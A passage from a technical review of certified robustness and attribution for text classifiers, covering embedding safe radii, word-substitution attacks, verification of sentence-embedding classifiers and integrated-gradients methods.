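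The two results are compatible because the bounds are far apart. On SST, the distance to the nearest harmful word averages about 15 times the certified radius for Keras and about 7 times for GloVe, so either embedding could have the larger true safe radius. The smaller certified radius for Keras may be due to a looser proof or to harmful vectors that don't correspond to any word.

The search results are also hard to compare, because the search takes its candidates from the classifier's own embedding. In an embedding trained on the task, a positive word's neighbours are mostly other positive words, so the search tries fewer replacements that should change the label. In GloVe, the neighbours also include antonyms. The Keras embedding has only 88,587 words, less than a quarter as many as GloVe, so the thousand nearest neighbours make up a larger share of its vocabulary. The lower success rate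 with Keras could therefore come from a more robust classifier or from an easier test.

The distances to harmful words also seem to depend more on the embedding than on the classifier. With GloVeTwitter, they are between 0.047 and 0.048 on all three datasets, although the search changed 21% of texts on one and 78% on another. This is probably because the candidates are always near neighbours, and the embedding determines how far apart neighbours are.

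La Malfa and colleagues' explanation therefore fits the sentiment results better than the topic results. They suggest that Keras vectors do better on relatively large datasets such as IMDB, but the size of the training set cannot be the reason, since AG News has 120,000 training texts and IMDB has 25,000. Text length is a more plausible reason. They used at most 49 words of each AG News item, about half as many as for an IMDB review, and the sentiment of a long review usually depends on many words. La Malfa and colleagues also warn that, for GloVe in high dimensions, a single distance does not retain enough information to judge how much a replacement matters.

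### Counter-fitted vectors

La Malfa and colleagues repeated the measurements on AG News with counter-fitted versions of the vectors. The radii below are for one word and, according to their appendix, use the L∞ distance.

| Embedding and dimensions | Radius, original | Radius, counter-fitted | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, counter-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, 5 | 0.072 | 0.145 | 41.4% | 46.4% |
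| Keras, 10 | 0.026 | 0.088 | 49.1% | 50.5% |
| Keras, 25 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 58.5% | 59.7% |
| Keras, 50 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Keras, 100 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| GloVe, 50 | 0.040 | 0.043 | 89.2% | 87.9% |
| GloVeTwitter, 25 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 84.8% | 84.6% |
| GloVeTwitter, 50 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 87.7% | 86.6% |
| GloVeTwitter, 100 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 83.3% | 88.3% |

Counter-fitting raised the certified radius in eight of the nine rows. La Malfa and colleagues describe the gain as up to twofold, though at 10 dimensions the radius more than tripled. The gains were largest for small Keras tables and held when several words could move. With five moving words, the radius for the 10-dimensional table rose from 0.005 to 0.016. The radius fell by a third for 50-dimensional GloVeTwitter, and the computation again returned no value for the counter-fitted 100-dimensional GloVe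 vectors. The radii vary greatly between words, and the average of 0.088 has a standard deviation of 0.087.

The AG News radii in the main results are labeled L2, but they match these L∞ values divided by √50. One of the two labels is probably wrong. The error would affect the trend across dimensions, because an L∞ radius does not need to be divided by the diagonal, but it would not affect comparisons between vectors of the same dimension.

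Because of the rescaling problem, a larger ball offers more protection against synonyms only if the distances to those synonyms have not grown in the same proportion. La Malfa and colleagues do not report these distances before and after counter-fitting. Huang and colleagues built their regions from actual synonyms, so their gains with counter-fitted vectors are easier to interpret.

### Keeping the list of replacements fixed

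A fairer comparison of embeddings tests every classifier with the same word replacements. Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) come close to this in *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, where they compare embeddings of different dimensions. They trained LSTM classifiers on fixed word2vec vectors with between 100 and 1,100 dimensions, then attacked each one with a method based on TextFooler, always drawing candidate replacements from the same counter-fitted vectors.

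On IMDB, the classifiers' accuracy under attack showed no trend as the number of dimensions grew. It was 26% at 100 dimensions and 28% at 1,100, and stayed between 22% and 33% at every size. On Twitter messages, accuracy under attack rose from 56.4% at 100 dimensions to 65.4% at 1,100, while accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed (78.6% and 79.8%). More dimensions therefore did not reduce robustness and may have improved it. These sizes start at 100, where La Malfa and colleagues' sizes end, so a real decline between 5 and 100 dimensions is still possible.

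Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude instead that an attack works only on classifiers of the same dimension as its target, and they propose a vote among classifiers of different dimensions as a defence. They also tested each set of altered texts on all the other classifiers, which it seldom fooled. For instance, the texts altered to fool the 100-dimensional IMDB classifier reduced its accuracy to 26%, but the other classifiers still scored between 69% and 82%.

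However, each word2vec classifier had a different dimension, so the only classifier with a matching dimension was the one the texts were altered for. Altered texts may simply transfer poorly between classifiers that were trained separately. Training a second classifier of the same dimension would have tested this. The figures support this explanation, because the texts transferred only slightly better between classifiers of similar dimension. On texts altered for the 1,000-dimensional IMDB classifier, the 1,050-dimensional classifier had 75% accuracy and the 100-dimensional one had 78%.

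They also measured how far the attacks moved the IMDB reviews. As the embeddings grew from 200 to 1,100 dimensions, the median L2 distance stayed at about 15 to 16. The median L1 distance, which adds up the changes in all coordinates, rose from 178 to 388, and the median L∞ distance fell from 3.4 to 2.1. The changes therefore seem to grow, shrink or stay about the same with dimension, depending on the measure.

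For the position of the vectors, Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, provide a better-controlled test. They train a word's vector to reduce

(average distance to its synonyms) − (average of min(distance, α) over random other words) + α

along with the classifier's ordinary loss. This pulls synonyms together and pushes other words away until they are α apart. Yang, Wang and He set α to 70% of the average distance between words before training. The synonyms are up to eight neighbours from a counter-fitted table. They then put the finished vectors into new classifiers, froze them and trained the rest in the ordinary way, as Dong and colleagues had done with their own vectors. The table shows accuracy on IMDB in percent, on unaltered reviews and under two searches.

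| Classifier and frozen vectors | Unaltered | PWWS | Alzantot and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, GloVe | 89.3 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| CNN, vectors trained in a CNN | 87.3 | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| LSTM, GloVe | 89.4 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| LSTM, vectors trained in a CNN | 87.9 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| BERT, its original vectors | 92.5 | 22.0 | 12.6 |
| BERT, vectors trained in BERT | 90.3 | 79.7 | 80.4 |

Each pair of rows uses the same architecture and permitted replacements, so the CNN's gain of almost 80 points comes from the vectors. The gain also appears with a different architecture. Performance on unaltered text drops by about two points.

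The distances after training explain the gain. The vector for "substantial" ended up an average of 0.0004 away from one group of its synonyms and 6.69 away from an unrelated group. Replacing it with one of those synonyms hardly changes the classifier's input. The safe radius doesn't need to grow, because the synonyms have moved into the ball. Pushing other words away also matters. When Yang, Wang and He set α to 0, chains of words with overlapping meanings collapsed together and accuracy on unaltered text was at its lowest. The searches used the same synonym lists as the training, so the protection probably weakens for synonyms that are not on those lists.

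Counting words also avoids comparing distances across embeddings. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines the radius as the largest number of words that an attacker can replace without changing the prediction, whichever words and substitutes the attacker chooses. For r replacements, there are at most C(n, r) · vʳ texts to test, where n is the number of words in the text and v the number of substitutes per word. With 25 words, ten substitutes per word and two replacements, that is 30,000 texts, few enough to test one by one. The radius is comparable across embeddings if the lists of substitutes are the same.

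A safe radius measures only the distance to the nearest failure. Yang, Huang and colleagues also estimated how common failures are by sampling random combinations of word replacements. On IMDB, attacks fooled BERT on more than 89.7% of texts by changing 4.5 words on average. Yet for about 90% of the texts, more than 90% of random combinations left the prediction correct.

### Using the radius to rank words

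La Malfa and colleagues also use the certified radius as an explanation. They vary one word's embedding at a time and treat a small radius as a sign that the word is important. Unlike LIME's linear model, this method accounts for bends in the decision boundary, though it needs more computation.

The safe radius and LIME disagree on two example texts. In a positive IMDB review, classified with 25-dimensional GloVeTwitter vectors, "many" had a small radius, but LIME did not rate it as significant. The tree search found that replacing "many" with "worst" changed the label to negative. In a health story from NEWS, an LSTM was sensitive to a colon that LIME also did not rate as significant.

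The replacement shows that the prediction is sensitive to the word in that position, but not that "many" helped to make the review positive, because "worst" adds a strong negative signal of its own. As an invented example, suppose embedding B also contains "film" at (0, 0.2) and "worst" at (−1.5, 0.2), and the classifier adds up x₁ over all the words. "Good film" scores 1.0, all of it from "good". But both words have a safe radius of 1.0, since moving either vector 1.0 to the left brings the score to zero. Replacing "film" with "worst" lowers the score to −0.5 and changes the label, although "film" contributed nothing to the original score.

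Every word also has the same radius, |score|/‖a‖, in any classifier that sums the word vectors and applies a linear score with weights a. Differences between words appear only when the network treats positions differently or when words interact. La Malfa and colleagues found that their LSTMs had smaller certified radii for the first words of a text, while their CNNs did not, so ranking words by radius in an LSTM partly reflects their position rather than their meaning. Deleting "many", or replacing words that have a larger radius with "worst", would have been a better test of how important "many" is.

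Shi and colleagues' similar ranking is better supported because they compared it with human sentiment labels. Both rankings use lower bounds instead of true radii, so a word can appear important because the bound is loose at its position.

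## Certifying classifiers that read sentence embeddings

The classifiers in the earlier experiments read one vector per word. A sentence encoder is a network that turns a whole sentence into a single vector, which a small classifier can take as its only input. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, certify classifiers of this kind. Their main example is a classifier that recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, such as "Are you a robot?" or "Am I speaking with a person?". They propose placing this classifier in front of a chatbot to pass such questions to a system with fixed answers, because new laws forbid chatbots from misleading people about being artificial.

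With sentence embeddings, a list of replacement words no longer determines the region to certify. The encoder combines the words, so a sentence with two edits can have an embedding outside a box that contains the embeddings for each edit alone. The certificate also covers only the classifier, which has 4,226 parameters (30 inputs, 128 hidden units and two outputs), and not the encoder that produces its input. Even the smallest encoder in the study has 22 million parameters.

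The volumes that Casadio and colleagues list are consistent with the figure of 30 inputs. An L∞ ball of radius 0.05 is a cube with sides of 0.1, and they give its volume as 10⁻³⁰, which is 0.1³⁰. The smallest encoder outputs 384 numbers per sentence, so the regions lie in a version of its embedding space with far fewer dimensions.

### Two senses of the embedding gap

An encoder maps every sentence to a vector, but most vectors do not correspond to any sentence. A region can therefore have a valid certificate and contain no sentence except the one at its centre. This is the first sense of the embedding gap, and it also applies to balls around word vectors.

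In the second sense, the gap is a mismatch of meaning, where a sentence of the wrong class can fall inside the region. Casadio and colleagues used the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?". One output was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences lie in a certified region, the certificate guarantees that the classifier gives them the same label, which is wrong for the second sentence.

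To find out which sentences a region of sentence vectors contains, people have to embed many sentences and check which vectors fall inside it, because there is no general way to turn a vector back into a sentence. They therefore can't review the region as they would a list of permitted words, by reading through it and removing the bad ones.

### From rephrasings to a certified box

Casadio and colleagues used two datasets. R-U-A-Robot has 3,400 questions to which a chatbot should reply that it is a machine, including 680 ambiguous ones, and 3,400 other sentences. The second dataset has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 non-medical ones. They certified only regions around the first class in each dataset, since the sentences in the other class don't share a meaning.

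The procedure first produces variants of each sentence. Simple rules introduce five kinds of typing error, as in "Are you a robt?", and six kinds of word-level change, including deleting a word, repeating one, changing the tense and adding a negation. Two language models, Polyjuice and Vicuna, rephrase whole sentences. The encoder then turns the original and its variants into vectors.

The convex hull of these vectors is impractical because the time needed to compute its faces grows roughly as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. Common verifiers are also designed for boxes. Casadio and colleagues make the boxes tighter by rotating the data before constructing them. They compute the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, where each row of X is a sentence vector. Multiplying X by V then aligns the directions in which the vectors vary most with the coordinate axes.

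A rotation would have helped in the three-word example, where one classifier on embedding A failed at a corner of the box around "good" and "great" but nowhere on the line between them. If we rotate the axes so that one runs along this line, the box shrinks to the line and the certificate succeeds. A single rotation of a whole dataset can't fit every group of variants this well.

Adversarial training then looks for the worst point in each box. Starting from a vector x in the box, it repeats the step

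x ← proj(x + γ · sign(∇loss))

which moves every coordinate in the direction that raises the loss. The function proj returns x to the box if the step has left it. The step size γ differs between coordinates because the box may be much wider in some than in others. The classifier trains on the resulting point with the original sentence's label.

The last step is verification. The verifier ERAN relies on bound propagation, so it can fail to certify boxes that are safe. Marabou, which builds on the Reluplex algorithm, works through the possible states of the ReLU units and gives a definite answer if it has enough time. For a classifier with ordinary training, Marabou certified 11.69% of the boxes around word-level variants, compared with 1.80% for ERAN. Marabou's figures may still be too low. In a test on the medical data, it certified 82.24% of the boxes, while another verifier, αβ-CROWN, certified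 88.41% of the same ones, probably because Marabou ran out of time on the boxes that only αβ-CROWN certified.

### Certified regions and the sentences they contain

Casadio and colleagues evaluate a set of regions with two measures. Verifiability is the share of regions that have a certificate. Generalisability is the share of a separate set of embedded variants, V, that fall inside at least one of the regions S₁, …, S_l:

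generalisability = |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |V|

For R-U-A-Robot, V contains 144,500 variants. The table shows the results for the smallest encoder. The adversarially trained classifiers were trained with the same type of region used to test them. The figures marked with an asterisk were computed with ERAN, and the other certified shares were computed with Marabou.

| Regions | Variants inside | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, adversarial training |
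|---|---|---|---|
| Balls of radius 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67%* | 98.22%* |
| Balls of radius 0.05 | 38.47% | 1.79% | 18.46% |
| Boxes around word-level variants | 47.67% | 11.69% | 45.12% |
| One box around the whole class | 50.91% | 0%* | 0%* |

Small balls are easy to certify but contain almost no sentences. Balls ten times as wide contain many more, but the classifier with ordinary training fails somewhere in nearly all of them. The boxes are easier to certify and contain more sentences than the balls of radius 0.05, although their average volume is nearly the same (1.28 · 10⁻³⁰ compared with 10⁻³⁰). The gain must therefore come from the boxes' shape and position.

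Comparing boxes by volume is misleading in 30 dimensions. The single box around the whole class has a volume 19 orders of magnitude larger than an average word-level box, but its sides are only about 4.6 times as long. It holds only three percentage points more of the variants, partly because Casadio and colleagues trimmed it to exclude every training sentence from the other class. This trimming also excluded many questions that belong in the box.

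Generalisability counts the variants in all regions, certified or not, so the 47.67% includes variants without a guaranteed label. If certified boxes hold as many variants as uncertified ones, about 22% of the variants lie in a certified box after adversarial training. The same estimate gives 7% for the balls of radius 0.05 and 2% for those of radius 0.005, so the boxes are still clearly the best choice.

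Their advantage may also come partly from the test, because the same rules produced the variants for the boxes and for V. A short question often has only one verb to negate or put in the past tense, so some of the variants that were meant to be new are probably identical to sentences used to build the boxes.

Casadio and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are easier to certify because they were trained on boxes built from variants, but the evidence is mixed. On R-U-A-Robot, a classifier trained on balls of radius 0.05 reached 41.93% on the word-level boxes, close to the 45.12% reached by training on the boxes themselves. On boxes around Polyjuice rephrasings of the medical queries, training on the boxes did much better than training on balls when verified with Marabou (82.24% compared with 66.22%), but slightly worse when verified with ERAN (57.36% compared with 59.76%).

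Adding the variants to the training data as ordinary examples helped much less than adversarial training. On the medical data, it reduced the certified share from over 60% to between 35% and 50%. Casadio and colleagues describe this as the general pattern, but on R-U-A-Robot, adding variants with typing errors raised the certified share for word-level boxes from 11.69% to 13.90%.

### Comparing three sentence encoders

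In a second set of experiments, Casadio and colleagues built each box from typing errors, word-level changes and Vicuna's rephrasings together. They compared a small encoder based on BERT, s-bert 22M, with two larger ones based on GPT, s-gpt 1.3B and s-gpt 2.7B. The numbers in the names are parameter counts. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sentences that belong to the class, with recall, the share of the class that the classifier flags. Each middle column gives the figure for ordinary training first, then the one for adversarial training. The last column gives the number of certified boxes that contain a sentence of the wrong class, for adversarial training only.

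| Dataset and encoder | F1 | Certified boxes | Boxes with a wrong sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, s-bert 22M | 93.4% / 91.3% | 2.56% / 15.92% | 1 |
| R-U-A-Robot, s-gpt 1.3B | 91.5% / 77.2% | 0.34% / 11.27% | 2 |
| R-U-A-Robot, s-gpt 2.7B | 91.8% / 75.1% | 0.35% / 11.63% | 1 |
| Medical, s-bert 22M | 94.2% / 95.3% | 58.71% / 70.61% | 0 |
| Medical, s-gpt 1.3B | 90.0% / 89.4% | 11.02% / 20.19% | 0 |
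| Medical, s-gpt 2.7B | 91.2% / 91.0% | 13.44% / 24.92% | 0 |

The smallest encoder gives the highest F1 and the most certified boxes on both datasets. The choice of encoder matters most on the medical data. After adversarial training on that data, the classifiers that use s-bert have about three times as many certified boxes as those that use s-gpt 2.7B, although their F1 scores are close.

The certified share has to be read alongside precision, because a classifier that flagged every sentence would have a certificate for every box. Adversarial training pushes the classifier in that direction, since it used only boxes from the class that the filter should flag. With s-gpt 2.7B on R-U-A-Robot, it raised recall to 99.8% but lowered precision to 60.2%. If the test set is evenly split, as the full dataset is, this classifier flags about 66% of the sentences that do not ask about the system's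 identity. For s-bert, the same calculation gives about 17%, up from 4% with ordinary training. Casadio and colleagues accept some false alarms because missing a question about identity could break the law, but a filter that wrongly flags two thirds of other sentences would be of little use.

They attribute the lower certified shares of the GPT encoders to larger boxes, whose volumes exceed those for s-bert by 52 to 55 orders of magnitude. In 30 dimensions, a factor of 10⁵² makes the sides about 54 times as long. The boxes could be larger simply because the GPT encoders output longer vectors. As with the radii around word vectors, the difference is hard to interpret without the distances between sentences in the same embedding.

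Casadio and colleagues also report the percentage of variants that lie inside certified boxes. For s-bert after adversarial training, it was 19.00% on R-U-A-Robot and 70.05% on the medical data, close to the percentages of boxes that were certified (15.92% and 70.61%). The figures are probably close because they counted the same variants that they had used to build the boxes. The totals, 44,013 and 15,530, match the numbers of variants generated for that purpose. A certified box always contains the variants used to build it, so we can probably learn little about new rephrasings from these percentages.

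### Sentences of the wrong class inside certified boxes

The embedding error is the share of regions that contain at least one embedded sentence from the wrong class. Casadio and colleagues measured it by embedding variants of the sentences in the other class, 40,270 of them for R-U-A-Robot. The highest error was 0.09% (three of 3,400 boxes), and the error was zero on the medical data.

The number of errors differs between classifiers that share the same boxes, so it evidently counts only errors in certified boxes. Dividing by all 3,400 boxes therefore understates the error rate. The classifier with three errors had about 744 certified boxes, a rate of 0.4%. For s-bert with ordinary training, the rate is one in 87, or about 1.1%.

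Certification itself keeps these rates low, because a box can't be certified if it contains a sentence of the wrong class that the classifier labels correctly. The only errors left are sentences that the classifier mislabels, such as "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?", which differs from a question about robots by one word. Some labels are also doubtful. The dataset lists "are robot you you a" as not asking about identity, though it closely resembles a scrambled variant of a sentence that does.

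The measure doesn't detect rephrasings that have lost the original meaning. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check 290 variants. Of 50 rephrasings of robot questions by Vicuna, one judge found that 20% no longer had the correct label, and the other found 24%. For the rule-based variants of these questions, the figures were 1% and 5%. These percentages are rough, because the judges often disagreed about which sentences had changed class (their agreement was 0.29, where 1 is perfect). In the experiments, every variant of a robot question still counts as a robot question. If a rephrasing has changed class, the box expands to include it, and its presence there counts as a success instead of an error.

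As a partial remedy, Casadio and colleagues dropped variants whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. With s-bert, this removed a third of Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions and raised the certified share from 15.92% to 21.89%. Smaller boxes are easier to certify, so the increase does not show that the filter removed the right sentences. Because the filter relies on the encoder's own distances, it also can't detect the sentences that cause embedding errors, which differ in meaning from the original but which the encoder places close to it.

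### Bounds on how far a few changed words move the vector

For some simpler embeddings, a proof can connect a region of vectors to a set of texts. Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, take three ways of turning a text into a vector and prove bounds for each on the L2 distance between the vectors of two texts that have the same length T and differ in s words.

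The first is concatenation, which joins the word vectors end to end. The squared distance between two texts is the sum of the squared distances at each position, and positions with the same word contribute nothing. If D is the largest distance between any two words in the vocabulary, then

distance ≤ D√s

In embedding A, the largest distance is 0.81, between "great" and "bad", so replacing four words moves a text of any length by at most 1.62.

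TF-IDF, an older method, gives a text one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary. If word j occurs mⱼ times in the text, its coordinate is (mⱼ/T) · vⱼ. The weight vⱼ is the logarithm of the number of documents in a collection divided by the number that contain the word, so rare words have large weights. Catellier and colleagues prove that

distance ≤ 4 · m_max · v_max · s / T

where m_max is the highest word count in the text and v_max the largest weight. A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. Each replacement lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so it moves the vector by at most √2 · v_max / T, and s replacements move it by at most s times as much. In both versions, the limit falls as the text gets longer. Many programs also scale TF-IDF vectors to length 1. For these, Catellier and colleagues prove a weaker limit that grows with √s and falls with √T.

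The third method, doc2vec, learns a vector q for a whole text. It chooses the q that best helps to predict each word, usually together with the ν words on either side. For a new text, the rest of the model stays fixed, and q minimises the average prediction loss plus a penalty on its own length. Replacing one word affects at most 2ν + 1 of the predictions in the average, which is a small share for a long text. The penalty keeps such a small change from moving the minimum far. Catellier and colleagues gradually change the old objective into the new one and bound how fast the minimum moves along the way. They show that q moves by at most L · s/T, provided that the share of replaced words is small enough. The constant L depends on the trained model and can be large.

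They also replaced random words in IMDB reviews. With five replacements, the distances for TF-IDF and doc2vec fell as the reviews got longer. As the number of replacements increased, the distances grew no faster than the proven bounds.

Such limits can close the embedding gap in its first sense. Suppose a TF-IDF table comes from 1,000 documents, so no weight exceeds ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. Replacing one word in a 200-word text moves its vector by at most √2 · 6.9/200 ≈ 0.049. A certificate for an L2 ball of radius 0.05 therefore covers every version of the text with one replaced word, without the need to generate those versions. In a 20-word text, one replacement can move the vector ten times as far, so the same certificate may not cover any one-word replacement.

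The proofs don't extend to the transformer encoders that Casadio and colleagues used. They also count every replaced word equally, whether "good" becomes "great" or "bad", so the limits don't address the second sense of the gap.

### Comparing edits that keep the meaning with edits that change it

Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, proposes measuring the two kinds of edit separately. For a text x, let R_inv be the largest distance from its vector to that of any edit that preserves the meaning. Let R_sig be the smallest distance to any edit that changes it. The embedding separates the two kinds around x if

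Δ² = R_sig² − R_inv² > 0

If "great" counts as a harmless edit of "good" in the three-word example, and "bad" as a change of meaning, then Δ² is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 in embedding A and 4.00 − 0.04 = 3.96 in embedding B. When Δ² is negative, every ball around x that contains all the harmless edits also contains an edit with a different meaning. If that edit belongs to another class, no accurate classifier can be certified on that ball. Rescaling the embedding uniformly does not change the sign of Δ², but stretching its axes unevenly can.

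Koomullil tested the condition on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits of each question, and three other language models checked them. Δ² was positive for only 30% of the questions when embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and for 20% with all-mpnet-base-v2, an open encoder. Koomullil attributes this to encoders placing short questions mainly by their wording. A negation changes one or two words, while a good paraphrase may change nearly all of them.

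The condition is strict because it compares the most distant of 25 paraphrases with the closest of 15 changes of meaning. One unusual paraphrase can make Δ² negative, even if the encoder separates most paraphrases from the changes. Adding more edits can lower Δ² but never raise it. A negative Δ² rules out a ball that contains all the paraphrases and none of the changes, though a box or another shape might still separate the two groups.

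For long paragraphs, Koomullil reports that Δ² was positive in 98% to 100% of cases. The limits that Catellier and colleagues proved for simpler embeddings can't explain this reversal, since a longer text reduces the effect of both kinds of edit. The questions in R-U-A-Robot are mostly short, so balls around them may well have the same problem as those around the HotpotQA questions. However, not every change of meaning matters to the filter. For example, "Are you not a robot?" is still a question about whether the chatbot is a machine.

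## Attributing a prediction to words through their vectors

Attributions aim to identify which words produced a prediction, whereas a certificate shows which changes leave the prediction the same. Many methods compute attributions from the gradient of the classifier's score F with respect to each word's vector.

The gradient alone can miss an important input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1 but is flat beyond x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, although x accounts for the whole rise. Their method, integrated gradients (IG), instead averages the gradient over a path.

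### From gradients to one number per word

IG compares the input x with a baseline b, an input that is meant to carry no information. It moves in a straight line from b to x and gives coordinate j the attribution

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions of all coordinates add up to F(x) − F(b), a property called completeness. This follows from the chain rule: at each point on the path, F changes at the rate Σⱼ (xⱼ − bⱼ) · ∂F/∂xⱼ, and integrating this rate gives the total change. If F(b) is close to zero, the attributions divide up the score itself.

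In practice, a sum over evenly spaced points replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of F(x) − F(b), and they recommend checking this each time.

For text, the baseline replaces the vector of every word, and all the words move along the path together. A reader wants one number per word rather than one per coordinate, so the usual practice is to add up the coordinates of each word's vector. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) writes the result as a dot product:

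attribution of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average gradient with respect to xᵢ along the path)

Suppose a text consists only of "good", with the vector (1.0, 0.2), and the score is F = x₁x₂. The path from a zero baseline is (α, 0.2α), where α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient of F is (x₂, x₁), which averages (0.1, 0.5) along the path. The attribution is 1.0 · 0.1 = 0.1 for the first coordinate and 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1 for the second, and the word's attribution is their sum, 0.2. This equals F(x) − F(b), since F is 0.2 at "good" and 0 at the baseline.

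Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network with Kim's architecture that predicts the type of answer a question requires. The attributions highlighted "how many" in questions with numerical answers, as expected. They also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

Gradients can also be integrated along paths other than the straight line. Every path gives the same total, because completeness fixes it, but when there are several words, the path determines how the total is divided among them. Suppose two words have one-coordinate vectors, 1 and 3, and the score is the smaller of the two. From a zero baseline, IG gives the first word 1 and the second word 0. Introducing one word at a time and averaging over both orders gives each word 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer over the other, but they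 prove that, among methods that use a single path, only the straight line always gives equal attributions to inputs with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. They also leave the choice of baseline open.

### No baseline is plainly neutral

A black picture is a valid image input with no objects in it, but text has no equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector, while acknowledging that it is not a valid input to a text network. They recommend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the shortest possible vector should represent the least important input.

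The choice of baseline changes the attributions even in the one-word example. With the baseline (0.5, −0.2), F(b) is −0.1, so the attribution of "good" rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The first coordinate of its vector now receives 0 and the second 0.3, whereas each received 0.1 with the zero baseline.

Other candidates are the vectors of the padding token, which fills up short texts, and of the mask token, which marks the gaps that models such as BERT are trained to fill. Enguehard (2023) argues for the mask token in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*. He says that training does not adjust the padding vector, so it could happen to lie close to a meaningful word, whereas the mask vector is trained to represent any word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) also prefer the mask token in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, but for nearly the opposite reason, suggesting that training may have adjusted the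 padding vector.

Sinha Roy and Kundu also measured a model's output on texts containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens. With 25 to 100 tokens, the output was between 0.05 and 0.08 for mask tokens and between 0.69 and 1.12 for padding. But with a single token, it was about 1.4 for both. The mask token is therefore close to neutral only in longer texts.

The case for the mask token is strongest for models that continue to predict masked tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for a language model trained to predict masked tokens at every position, where it represents the absence of information. Only the two ends of the path from mask to word are states that the model saw in training, although the paper describes the whole path this way. The points in between are mixtures of the two vectors and correspond to no token.

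### Points on the path are not words

The mixtures are a separate problem because IG gives the gradients at these unfamiliar points the same weight as gradients at other points. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that IG from a zero baseline performed poorly on large language models. In one example, it attributed too much influence to early tokens and obscured the decisive word, "Columbia".

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes closer to real words. Their method, DIG, starts at the word and works back towards the baseline:

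- It chooses an anchor from among the current word's nearest neighbours.
- It keeps each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the word's value and the baseline's. It replaces the others with values one small step from the word towards the baseline.
- It computes the gradient at the adjusted point, then repeats the search from the anchor.

One version of DIG picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and the other picks the neighbour with the most coordinates already in range.

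In embedding A from the three-word example, both versions would choose "bad" as the first anchor for "good". With a zero baseline, the first coordinate of "bad", 0.9, lies between 0 and 1.0, so only the second needs adjusting, while both coordinates of "great" are out of range. With five steps, the adjusted point is (0.9, 0.16). A path that stays near real words can therefore pass close to an antonym. Sanyal and Ren acknowledge that their search takes little account of meaning.

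To test whether attributions are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the classifier used, Sanyal and Ren removed the 20% of words with the highest attributions and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted label. This drop is called comprehensiveness, and higher is better. On SST-2, the two-way version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, DIG raised it from 0.248 to 0.310 for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. Two related measures also mostly improved. The exception among nine combinations of model and dataset was RoBERTa on IMDB, where IG did better. In a separate test, people also ranked DIG's explanations as better justifications of the predictions, but an explanation can look convincing without being faithful.

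The gain over IG probably does not come from the path being closer to words. DIG reduced the average distance from the path to the nearest word by about a third for DistilBERT on SST-2, from 0.344 to 0.229. Across the nine combinations, however, the correlation between this distance and one of the faithfulness measures ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, and each correlation was computed from only three methods. Choosing anchors at random from the entire vocabulary also gave most of the gain over IG on IMDB.

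Sinha Roy and Kundu object that DIG's path can wander and that its points can be unevenly spaced. They compared the sum of DIG's attributions with F(x) − F(b) and found median errors of 30% to 110%. For DistilBERT on SST-2, they found a median error of 33%, while Sanyal and Ren had reported an average below 5%. Neither paper explains the difference. Sinha Roy and Kundu propose placing points evenly on the straight line and taking an anchor near each one. This reduced the errors to between 15% and 31%, still well above the 5% limit that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

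### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard raises a different objection to IG, which is that it moves every word at once, so the text in the middle of the path may mean something quite different from the original. His method, Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG), moves each word separately from the baseline to its own vector while holding all the others fixed, and then rescales the results.

The table gives his comprehensiveness figures. In each cell, the first is for a padding baseline and the second is for a mask baseline.

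| Dataset and model | IG | DIG | SIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, DistilBERT | 0.251 / 0.445 | 0.310 / 0.384 | 0.466 / 0.473 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 0.227 / 0.405 | 0.249 / 0.263 | 0.398 / 0.440 |
| SST-2, BERT | 0.235 / 0.345 | 0.292 / 0.287 | 0.393 / 0.392 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.186 / 0.534 | 0.297 / 0.304 | 0.585 / 0.564 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.169 / 0.441 | 0.187 / 0.186 | 0.291 / 0.404 |
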